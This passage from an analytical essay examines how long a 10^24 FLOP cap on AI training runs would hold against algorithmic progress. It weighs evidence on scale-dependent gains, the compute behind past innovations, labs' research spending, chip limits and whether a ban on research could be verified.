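The median is the right number for deciding whether a cap is worthwhile, since that depends on how much time the cap is likely to gain. The short end of the range is better for setting the date by which a lower cap or restrictions on research must be ready. Preparing those measures early is much less burdensome than imposing them early, and governments can wait to use them if progress is slow.

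If a cap takes effect in a year, it would protect for seven months at the short end of Ho's range. If it takes effect in two years, 10^24 FLOP may by then already be enough to match today's largest run. The chance of that is 26% on Ho's guess and 48% on Scher's (own arithmetic).

An agreement can also fail before the gap closes. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, compute keeps growing, so a country that cheats can catch up faster and its rival has less time to respond. After 18.9 months, under his assumptions, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. The numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed national payoffs, but they are a reason to have the next measure ready well before the cap is expected to stop holding.

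## Do the gains continue when training runs cannot grow?

Researchers have measured algorithmic progress only in years when the largest training runs were growing, and a cap would end that growth. If a better method helps small runs as much as large ones, progress at the cap can continue at its old pace. But some methods save more compute the larger the run, so developers can get more out of them each year just by training bigger models, a source of progress that would stop under a cap.

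### Parallel and diverging lines

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models trained with the same methods fall roughly on a rising straight line. A better method gives a new line. If the new line is parallel to the old one, the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere, so a method that saves a factor of three at 10^22 FLOP also saves a factor of three at 10^26. The holding-time formula assumes parallel lines. If the new line is steeper, the saving grows with the size of the run, which is called a scale-dependent gain.

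In the Rosetta Stone paper's equation, capability = k × ln(compute) + b, algorithmic progress can raise either the intercept b or the slope k. Ho and colleagues attribute all progress to b in their estimates and consider progress in k in an appendix. If each run's compute stays fixed, a year of progress in b adds the same capability to every run, while a year of progress in k adds more to larger runs.

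As a made-up example of how much this could matter for a cap, suppose that each year's line crosses today's at 10^20 FLOP and that the slope rises each year by a tenth of today's value. A run of 10^26 FLOP is six orders of magnitude above the crossing. After one year, it would achieve what takes 6.6 orders with today's methods, a saving of 10^0.6, or 4×. A run of 10^24 FLOP is four orders above the crossing, and today's largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 6.7 orders above it. For the smaller run to match the larger run's present performance, the slope must be 6.7/4 times today's, or about 67% steeper, which takes 6.7 years. The table compares this with parallel lines that move by 3× a year (own arithmetic).

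| Cap (FLOP) | Saving after one year, steeper line | Holding time, steeper line | Holding time, parallel lines at 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.6× | 23.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 10^24 | 2.5× | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 10^26 | 4.0× | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

If the lines are parallel, lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 makes it hold 4.2 years longer. If they diverge, it holds nearly 17 years longer, because the smaller run has a larger gap to close and also gains less from each new method. The exact figures depend on where the lines cross, which nobody knows. But if progress mostly changes the line's slope, the simple formula underestimates how long very low caps would hold and overestimates it for caps near the frontier.

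Lifting a cap would also be more abrupt if the lines diverge. After four years in this example, new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 40 at 10^24 FLOP and about 480 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of today's largest run. A company that immediately returned to that size would have about 480 times the effective compute of today's largest run, compared with 81 times if the lines had moved in parallel at 3× a year (own arithmetic). This assumes that methods developed on capped runs still work in much larger ones.

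### Which past inventions depended on scale?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to find out which kind of line real inventions produce, though the researchers have since revised their numbers. The study behind the usual 3× figure implies that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they wanted to know which inventions account for that gain.

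The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced one part of the model at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error in predicting text. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from changing the point at which the model rescales its internal numbers. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters saved 1.67×, a better way of encoding word order 1.44×, and a different mathematical function inside each layer 1.17×. The schedule for shrinking the size of the adjustments during training hardly mattered.

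The savings also overlapped. When the researchers put four old parts back into the transformer at once, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are. For the same reason, multiplying the savings reported for individual methods will probably overestimate total progress.

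Next they trained families of models of different sizes to see how the savings changed with compute. One family used a modern transformer. Another used a transformer with its newer parts removed, close to the original 2017 design. A third used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design for language models before the transformer. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

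For each family, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

error above the minimum = a × compute^(−α)

where the minimum is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. A larger α means that the error falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the old one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformers therefore improve at almost the same rate, so the small inventions made after 2017 barely tilted the line. The LSTM falls further and further behind. It needed 7.9 times the compute of the modern transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times to reach a lower one. On these fits, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4 (own arithmetic).

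The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A 2020 scaling rule put most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022 another group showed that parameters and text should grow about equally. The old rule wastes little compute in small runs but a great deal in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from published formulas rather than experiments, and got 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of a notable model in 2023. The same formula gives about 18× at 10^24 FLOP (own arithmetic). Developers under a cap could not gain this saving again, because today's methods already include it.

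At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains multiply to about 3,360×. Switching from the LSTM to a transformer scaled by the old rule contributes 352×, the corrected rule 3.7×, and all the scale-independent inventions together only 2.6×. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. If the original 22,000× figure is right, a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, which could come from better data, untested inventions or error in the fits.

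At 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the old trend of cheaper computer chips, would give over ten years.

### Eight years or twenty-three

The same inventions, made between 2012 and 2023, produced a gain of 3,360× or 20× depending on the size of the training run. Over those eleven years, the larger gain averages 2.1× a year and the smaller 1.3×. A capped run would close a 500-fold gap in about 8 years at the faster rate and about 23 years at the slower one (own arithmetic).

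This calculation illustrates how sensitive the answer is and is not a forecast for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Both totals compare modern methods with an LSTM, which nobody would use under a cap. They leave out post-training, and a run at the cap would be 77 times larger than the larger of the two reference runs. The small-scale figure also leaves out some known improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues add published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece, the total for very small runs rises to about 76×. That is 1.5× a year and would give a holding time of 16 years (own arithmetic).

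The headline number has also changed between versions of the paper. Epoch AI used an earlier version's gain of more than 20,000× at 10^23 FLOP, or 2.23× a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote 2.5× a year at the frontier and 1.5× for small runs. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of the earlier version, extrapolated to 2025, whereas the current version stops at 2023. Part of the fall from 20,000× to 3,360× must come from the smaller reference run, since a scale-dependent gain looks bigger when extrapolated further.

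### Progress compared with what?

Scale-dependent gains make it hard to give a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but by the same method. Compared with an LSTM, algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year, because the transformers' advantage over an LSTM trained with the same compute grows with scale. The series is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

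Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A high rate of improvement relative to an old method does not guarantee any progress relative to current methods.

Under a cap, algorithmic gains have to be measured against today's methods, since those determine the gap. Developers limited to 10^24 FLOP can't close it with the same methods, however fast earlier developers improved on the LSTM. They need new methods, and the relevant measure is how much compute those save in a run of 10^24 FLOP. The figure of 2.1× a year doesn't measure that, even if every step behind it is right. The true rate at the cap could be lower if most of the historical gain came from growing runs, or higher if recent improvements in data and post-training outweigh everything in the paper.

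The paper also suggests that progress comes in a few large jumps. The two large changes date from 2017 and 2022, and most of the changes the researchers tested from the years between saved little compute. If that pattern continued under a cap, the cap might hold well for years and then fail within months, a risk that an estimate based on an average yearly rate would miss. A single new design that saved 352× at the relevant scale, as the transformer apparently did, would shrink a gap from 500× to 1.4× (own arithmetic).

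### A model in which the cap never wears out

Effective compute treats a tenfold better method as equal to a tenfold larger run. Cunningham and colleagues write this usual assumption as

capability = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A keeps growing, capability grows without limit even when T is fixed. For contrast, they offer an extreme case of dependence on scale:

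capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. While A is smaller than T, the formula is the usual one and better methods have their full effect. Once A reaches T, further improvements add nothing because the run is too small to exploit them. With T fixed by law, capability stops rising at T².

A cap could then hold forever, but only against capabilities above that ceiling. In this model, A can be read as the smallest run that makes full use of the methods available at the time. Suppose today's methods need 10^22 FLOP for that. A run capped at 10^24 FLOP could then benefit from methods up to 100 times better than today's. At 3× a year, capped models would improve for 4.2 years and then stop at the level that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. That is a fifth of the compute used in the largest known run, so capped models would never match that run. If today's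 methods need only 10^21 FLOP, there is room for a 1,000-fold improvement. This is more than the 500-fold gap between the cap and the largest known run, so the cap would fail after 5.7 years, as the ordinary formula predicts (own arithmetic).

The cap's level matters because raising it tenfold raises the ceiling on effective compute a hundredfold. If today's methods need 10^22 FLOP, a cap of 10^25 would leave room for a 1,000-fold improvement when a 50-fold improvement is enough to close the gap, so the cap would fail on schedule. A cap of 10^23 would leave room for only a 10-fold improvement against a 5,000-fold gap, so the gains would run out before closing it.

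A hard ceiling is unrealistic for AI. Gundlach and colleagues found that even in runs of about 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of MIRI's cap, modern methods were 7.9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM. Their fitted curves have no ceiling either, since a steeper line still means more capability from a run of fixed size. The extreme model does show that a steady supply of better algorithms can defeat a cap only if those algorithms work in runs of the permitted size. One of the most important recent methods does, since Alibaba's small Qwen3 model learned to reason with less than 10^24 FLOP in total.

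### How far the experiments reach

Cunningham and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong because progress has favoured large runs. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates nearly five orders of magnitude beyond that, and MIRI's cap is nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond it (own arithmetic). The difference in slope between designs might shrink or grow over such a range.

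Small errors in the slopes also change the total gain greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer's α and the LSTM's by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves in agreement with the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Those totals correspond to yearly gains of 1.8× and 2.6×, which would close a 500-fold gap in 11 and 6.5 years (own arithmetic). Across that range, the two scale-dependent inventions still account for most of the gain.

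The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers of every size, while hardly anyone has studied how to scale an LSTM, so better settings might reduce its disadvantage. Many researchers similarly believed that an older rule for adjusting parameters was much worse for transformers, until one study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Earlier studies also disagree about whether a model's design affects the slope. Several found little effect, but one on speech found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do.

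The team ran no experiments on data, which may be the larger omission. In one comparison they cite, most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the creators of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. Better data could also make the line steeper, which would help large runs most. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks fixed compute may limit progress from data less than progress from algorithms, which fits the recent gains made without much growth in training compute.

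The experiments also don't cover post-training, which now takes up much of developers' effort and may have scale-dependent gains too. Epoch AI points to a study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. Epoch AI also suggests that training a model to reason would not have helped one as small as GPT-2, although someone could have thought of the idea at that scale. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is far above GPT-2's training compute, so these examples don't show that the cap would block such methods. The next important method might need a larger run than the cap allows, but no one can know that in advance.

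### What models of a fixed size have done

The most direct check is to compare earlier and later models trained with about the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues made this comparison in 19 overlapping bands of training compute between about 10^23 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In each band, they fitted a line to the capability of the best models over time. Capability rose in every band, by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their scale, with a median of about 0.4. For comparison, GPT-5 is about half a unit above GPT-4.5.

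In the four bands closest to MIRI's cap, capability rose by 0.3 units a year. With the paper's average value of k, a 500-fold gap in compute corresponds to 1.04 units, so a capped run would close it in about 3.5 years at that rate (own arithmetic). The paper's main estimate of 6× a year gives the same answer.

The yearly gain doesn't clearly increase from the lowest compute band to the highest, as it should if progress strongly favoured large runs. Capability rose fastest in the lowest band, by 1.6 units a year, and by 1.2 in the two highest, which contain only three models each. Between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it rose by 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers consider this method unreliable and say they have too little data to test whether progress depends on scale. The results don't rule out such dependence, but they show that models near the size of the cap kept improving without using more compute.

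The line-based estimates of catch-up progress support the same conclusion, since growing runs cannot have produced those savings. If anything, a method that works best at large scale should make such a line flatter, because each new record is set by a smaller run. Yet these lines fall by around 10× to 20× a year, far faster than the 2.1× that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for pre-training. Many of the models behind these lines also used compute within about a factor of ten of MIRI's cap, whereas the experiments with LSTMs used a ten-millionth of the cap or less.

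However, these small models improved while other developers were training much larger ones. The makers of small models could copy methods that had worked at large scale and train on text that larger models had written. Under a cap, existing large models would remain available for a while, but no better ones would replace them. The evidence therefore supports fast progress up to the level of today's best models, but is much weaker for progress beyond it. Dependence on scale is a weak reason to lower the 10× to 20× range for catch-up progress, but a better reason to expect frontier progress at the cap to be slower than it was when runs were growing.

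### Would researchers find methods suited to small runs?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past inventions favoured large runs. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work better with more compute and had little reason to look for ones that make the best of a fixed amount. If a cap made that amount permanent, researchers would turn to the neglected methods. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent, because they can't afford more compute. On this view, the historical pattern is partly a result of growing compute and would not continue once that growth stopped.

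The contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible gives the argument some support. Of the 30-fold saving in operations since 2019, contestants have achieved about fifteenfold since 2024, leaving only twofold for the previous five years (own arithmetic). Progress sped up when people aimed at a fixed small run. But contestants were working on a problem that others had largely ignored, so easy improvements remained, and their runs are tiny compared with MIRI's cap.

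Easy improvements are probably scarcer at 10^24 FLOP. Companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training have long been looking for methods that cut the cost of every run, and a cap would give them no new reason to look. Redirected research would add only methods that help at 10^24 FLOP but do little at 10^26, which companies have had reason to pass over. Nobody knows how many of those exist. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, suspects that inventions that greatly improve models at constant compute are hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them. This inference is weak for methods that nobody had a reason to look for, though it is fair for methods useful at every scale.

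Companies also had reasons to make moderately sized models good. Small models cost less to run for customers, and a laboratory with fewer chips can compete only by using them better. Companies have therefore already done some research on runs near the cap, which makes a sudden burst of discoveries after a cap less likely and a complete halt implausible.

Dependence on scale also matters for MIRI's other proposal, restricting research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls it moderate evidence that governments would fail if they tried to limit algorithmic progress without also limiting compute. A company barred from inventing new methods could still get larger savings from existing ones by training larger models. A compute cap would prevent this, but researchers could still look for better ways to use 10^24 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on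 compute could make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as harder to use, because such methods may look unremarkable in a small test.

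## Can algorithms be improved without large experiments?

Researchers find better training methods by running experiments, which use compute. If the important experiments have to be large, a cap will slow the discovery of new methods, and capped runs will take longer to catch up than the formula predicts. If small experiments are enough, better methods will keep arriving at about the old pace.

### Thirty-six innovations and what they cost

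*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute past discoveries had taken. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants research restrictions alongside a cap. His result supports that position, so it deserves a close check.

He chose two models whose developers had described their methods in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the reports on these models and three earlier ones they built on, he listed 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used. For each innovation, he added up the operations needed to train every model in the original paper. The experiments behind the transformer, for example, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips.

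He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips but few operations. For example, a new way of splitting a model across thousands of chips gives mathematically the same result as the old way, so its inventors only have to run it briefly to see whether it is faster. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits. His limits apply to everything a researcher or company computes over some period, whereas MIRI's cap applies to each training run. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10^21 FLOP, would have allowed about half of the innovations. Limiting hardware to the speed of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

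However, experiments are becoming more expensive. Excluding nine innovations that used negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop each new one grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14× a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since performance per dollar rose about 1.3× a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

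Barnett lists the compute for every innovation. The table shows how many would have fitted within each of four total compute budgets (own calculation).

| Total budget (FLOP) | All 36 innovations | The 23 that change the calculation | The 8 from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 29 | 16 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 36 | 23 | 8 |

The middle column leaves out 13 innovations that perform mathematically the same calculation more efficiently. These mostly save time or memory, which makes training cheaper. They do little to reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability, so they can't do much to weaken a cap on FLOP. Of the other 23 innovations, fewer than a third fit within 10^21 FLOP.

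Barnett's finding of "about half" also depends on older work. None of the eight innovations from 2024 fits within 10^21 FLOP. Their median is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take eight H100s about a year at half their peak speed (own arithmetic). The finding about eight H100s doesn't cover these innovations, because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36, all from 2023 or earlier. A total budget as small as GPT-2's training compute would therefore hinder today's research much more than his headline finding suggests.

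A cap of 10^24 FLOP on each run is far looser than that. Each innovation on the list took less than 10^24 FLOP in total, so none of the published experiments would have broken MIRI's cap. All 36 together took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP (own arithmetic), less than half of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Even if the median innovation takes 10^24 FLOP by 2028, researchers could stay within the cap by splitting that total across several runs.

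### Does it matter which innovations were cheap?

Counting innovations gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer, but a cap might allow dozens of minor discoveries and still block the most important one.

Past discoveries give little support to this worry. The transformer, by far the largest contributor in the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, was among the innovations on Barnett's list that needed the least compute. The experiments behind the other large contributor, the corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and text, took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, about a hundred times GPT-2's training compute but a tenth of MIRI's cap. Giving more weight to the most important innovations therefore strengthens Barnett's conclusion.

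A second problem is that an idea found in a small run may need a large run to confirm it. Barnett counts only the compute used in the paper that introduced each innovation, and he acknowledges that confirming the innovation at scale may take much more.

Under a cap, though, developers only need to know whether a method works in runs of the permitted size, and they can legally test it at that size. Nobody may use a method that helps only above 10^24 FLOP, so failing to discover it doesn't make the cap last longer. Large tests would matter mainly to a company preparing for the end of the cap. The cap could still slow research if very large runs teach researchers things that also help in smaller ones.

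Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, so researchers probably used far more compute than he counts. But they had plenty of compute and little reason to use it sparingly. Under a strict limit, they would run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for methods that need less compute to develop, so his figures may still be higher than what they needed.

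The biggest gap in the catalogue is post-training. Barnett covers only pre-training methods in models whose developers published the details, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning at companies that don't publish their methods. Post-training experiments used to need less compute, but that may no longer be true now that companies use so much more compute for post-training.

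### Methods that help small models and methods that don't

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues ask which methods would still help if compute stopped growing. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if its gains vary with scale. They measure each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an older method would need to do as well.

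From published papers, the researchers estimate a gain of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, both of which they class as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods gave smaller gains. Rotary embeddings, which encode word order, gave 1.7×, and layer normalisation, which keeps a model's internal numbers in a steady range, gave 1.67×. The researchers conclude that hardware limits would slow progress, since the largest gains tend to come from methods that need scale, but would not stop it.

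That conclusion is weaker for a cap of 10^24 FLOP than for a very low one. The transformer's gain was measured on translation models that took between about 3 × 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP to train, so a compute-dependent method can still show a gain far below the cap. Sanderson and colleagues say mixture-of-experts models show their greatest benefits above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap.

They also ran their own experiments on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps, first in a basic form and then with one or more methods added. The basic model's final error was the target, and the gain was 50,000 divided by the number of steps the modified model needed to reach that error. If the modified model never reached the target, they compared the two models at the lowest error it did reach. A gain below 1 means the method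 wasted compute.

| Method added | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The last four rows involve attention, the part of a transformer that relates each piece of text to the others. FlashAttention performs the same calculation but moves data around the chip more efficiently. It cut training time for the larger model from 484 to 320 minutes without reducing the number of operations, so it would help a developer limited by its number of chips but not one limited by a cap on FLOP.

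The results only partly fit the researchers' categories. The two compute-dependent methods improved with scale, but neither became better than the basic model. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half in a model only about twice as large. If that decline continued, these methods would do little for a run at MIRI's cap. The decline probably wouldn't continue so simply, because the researchers stopped training at 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000.

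At least one figure also looks wrong. The paper reports a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model. Under the paper's own rule, the gain should be at least 1, because sparse attention reached a lower error than the basic model (3.418 compared with 3.542).

The experiments show that someone with very little compute can measure real improvements, but not how much improvement remains, because every method in the table dates from 2022 or earlier and developers already know them all. The experiments also leave out better data and reinforcement learning.

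### Most research compute never goes into a final run

A cap on single training runs would leave most of a company's research compute unrestricted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models.

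The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, as reported by journalists. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the $1 billion being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending for 2024 at $2 billion. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately, from the likely number of chips, the length of each run and rental prices. The split is therefore rough, but the final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to reach half of the total.

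The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, both smaller than OpenAI, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Almost 40% of MiniMax's training compute went to a single video model, for which the estimate is very uncertain. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

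This spending also suggests how much compute Barnett's catalogue leaves out. At $2 per H100-hour, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute other than final runs would buy about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the chips averaged only a tenth of their rated speed. That is more than 500 times the compute behind all 36 published innovations (own arithmetic). Some of it produced data and unreleased models rather than new methods. Even so, either finding good methods takes far more compute than the successful papers report, or companies with plenty of compute use more than they need. Which explanation is right matters little under a cap on runs, because that compute would still be available, but it matters a great deal under a limit on chips.

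Companies now have much more research compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could do about 3,400 runs of 10^24 FLOP every 90 days (own arithmetic). A cap would also free some chips for experiments. If OpenAI had spent all the money for its final runs in 2024 on other research instead, that research would have had 11% more compute (own arithmetic).

A lab can spend more on research compute even as its final training runs get smaller. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

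Companies that are catching up may also need fewer experiments, since they can copy methods that already work or train on the output of better models. Denain and Wu suggest this is partly why final runs made up a higher share of MiniMax's compute, citing Anthropic's accusation that the company extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai doesn't fit the explanation well, and three companies are too few to test it.

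### Must experiments grow with the largest models?

Economists disagree about whether research needs more compute as frontier models grow. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four laboratories divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024 to find out whether more research labour could make up for a lack of compute. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can easily replace the other and near 0 if research needs both in fixed proportions.

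The answer depended on how they counted compute. When they used total research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could largely replace compute. When they instead divided research compute by the compute of the largest training runs, to get the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its best model, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments at that scale.

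Neither result implies that a cap on runs would slow research. On the first view, only total research compute matters, and the cap doesn't reduce it. On the second, the cap reduces the compute each full-size experiment needs. If the largest legal run falls from 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, the same research compute is enough for 500 times as many of them (own arithmetic). Research at the permitted size could even speed up until it ran short of researchers or ideas.

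Whitfill and Wu did not study caps, and their data are poor. They have 27 yearly observations and assume that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments need to grow with frontier runs. That uncertainty matters little for a cap on runs alone, because the cap stops the runs from growing.

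### Which limits would slow research?

Governments could restrict more than the size of a training run. The table compares how three policies would affect the inputs to research. It treats chip limits and research restrictions as separate additions to the cap, although MIRI's draft includes both.

| Input | Cap on runs only | Cap and chip limits | Cap and research restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
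| Largest experiment | Falls to the cap | Falls to the cap or lower | Falls to the cap |
| Total experiment compute | Stays the same or rises | Falls or stops growing | Falls as projects close |
| Researchers | Little change | Little direct change | Falls |
| Publication | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Funding | May fall | Probably falls | Falls most |

A cap of 10^24 FLOP that applied only to training runs would probably have little direct effect on the discovery of better algorithms. Barnett's catalogue, the spending figures and both of Whitfill and Wu's results support this. Companies might earn less without better models and cut their research budgets, but nobody has estimated that effect.

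Limits on chips could do more, because they reduce the total amount of experimenting. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a model of how much more. They assume that the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, A, depends on experiment compute, E, and on how far methods have already advanced:

improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ describes how much extra compute speeds up research, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) equals λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute (E). If experiment compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast. If it stops growing, progress gradually slows toward zero.

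The researchers also give a version in which progress depends on staff as well as compute. It uses earlier estimates for OpenAI, with a λ/β of 0.95 and weights of about one third for compute and two thirds for staff. If experiment compute grows 4× a year, as OpenAI's total compute did in 2024 and 2025, and staff grow 1.6×, algorithms improve 2.1× a year. If governments freeze the number of chips and staff keep growing, the rate falls towards 1.35× a year, which cuts yearly progress by about 60% in orders of magnitude (own arithmetic). The model's starting rate is far below the 10× to 20× that fits catch-up progress, so the proportional loss is more useful than the rates.

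In their model, Whitfill and colleagues treat experiment compute as a driver of the discovery of new methods, but they have little direct evidence for this. They compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the length of the tasks a model can complete rises steadily with training compute. That supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the effect of experiment compute.

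Barnett's data suggest that a chip limit would have to be very low to have a large effect. Of the 23 innovations with hardware figures, 16 needed no more computing speed than 16 H100s provide, which is the amount MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored (own arithmetic), although all of them date from 2023 or earlier. He projects that the median innovation in 2028 will need 1,000 H100s, which implies that the same limit would restrict research more each year.

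American export controls are the nearest real example of a chip limit. Sanderson and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better. They take this as a sign that hardware limits can't stop progress. But they also quote DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the company's problem was never money but bans on chips. DeepSeek might have progressed faster without the controls, though nobody knows how much faster.

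Legal restrictions on research would reduce the number of people looking for better methods. If staff have twice the weight of compute, as in the version above, removing 90% of the researchers reduces research effort by 79%, while removing 90% of the experiment compute reduces it by 53% (own arithmetic). If research needs the two in fixed proportions, either cut reduces it by 90%. These figures only illustrate the formulas. No government has restricted AI research on this scale, so nobody has measured what a ban would achieve.

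### Could anyone verify a ban on research?

A ban would be very hard to verify, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. Sixteen H100s at half speed could repeat all the published experiments behind the transformer in less than an hour and a half (own arithmetic), so watching data centers would not reveal such work. MIRI's draft would restrict even improvements in the efficiency of AI development, which include a lot of ordinary engineering. Earlier attempts to control knowledge are also discouraging. The United States once treated encryption software as a munition, but it struggled to stop the spread abroad and dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

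MIRI researcher Scher acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that compliance would be difficult to verify. Scher still argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that a lasting halt must cover algorithms and data as well as compute.

A ban could slow research a great deal even if it didn't catch every violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Many would change fields rather than risk prison. Inspectors would also check the larger legal training runs for unapproved methods.

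Less research would be published too, and developers seem to rely heavily on others' work. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed only five. He suspects even that count overstates the company's contribution, since developers tend to cite their own work. A secret group cut off from new publications would have to make most such discoveries by itself. It would also have trouble raising money. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year without being at the frontier, and few private investors would put such sums into an illegal project.

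This reply is convincing for companies, universities and small groups. It is weaker for a government that secretly breaks the agreement, because the government could pay researchers, protect them from prosecution and give them chips hidden from inspectors. The small number of skilled people would also matter less if AI systems could do much of the research.

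## How does the answer change if research slows down or speeds up?

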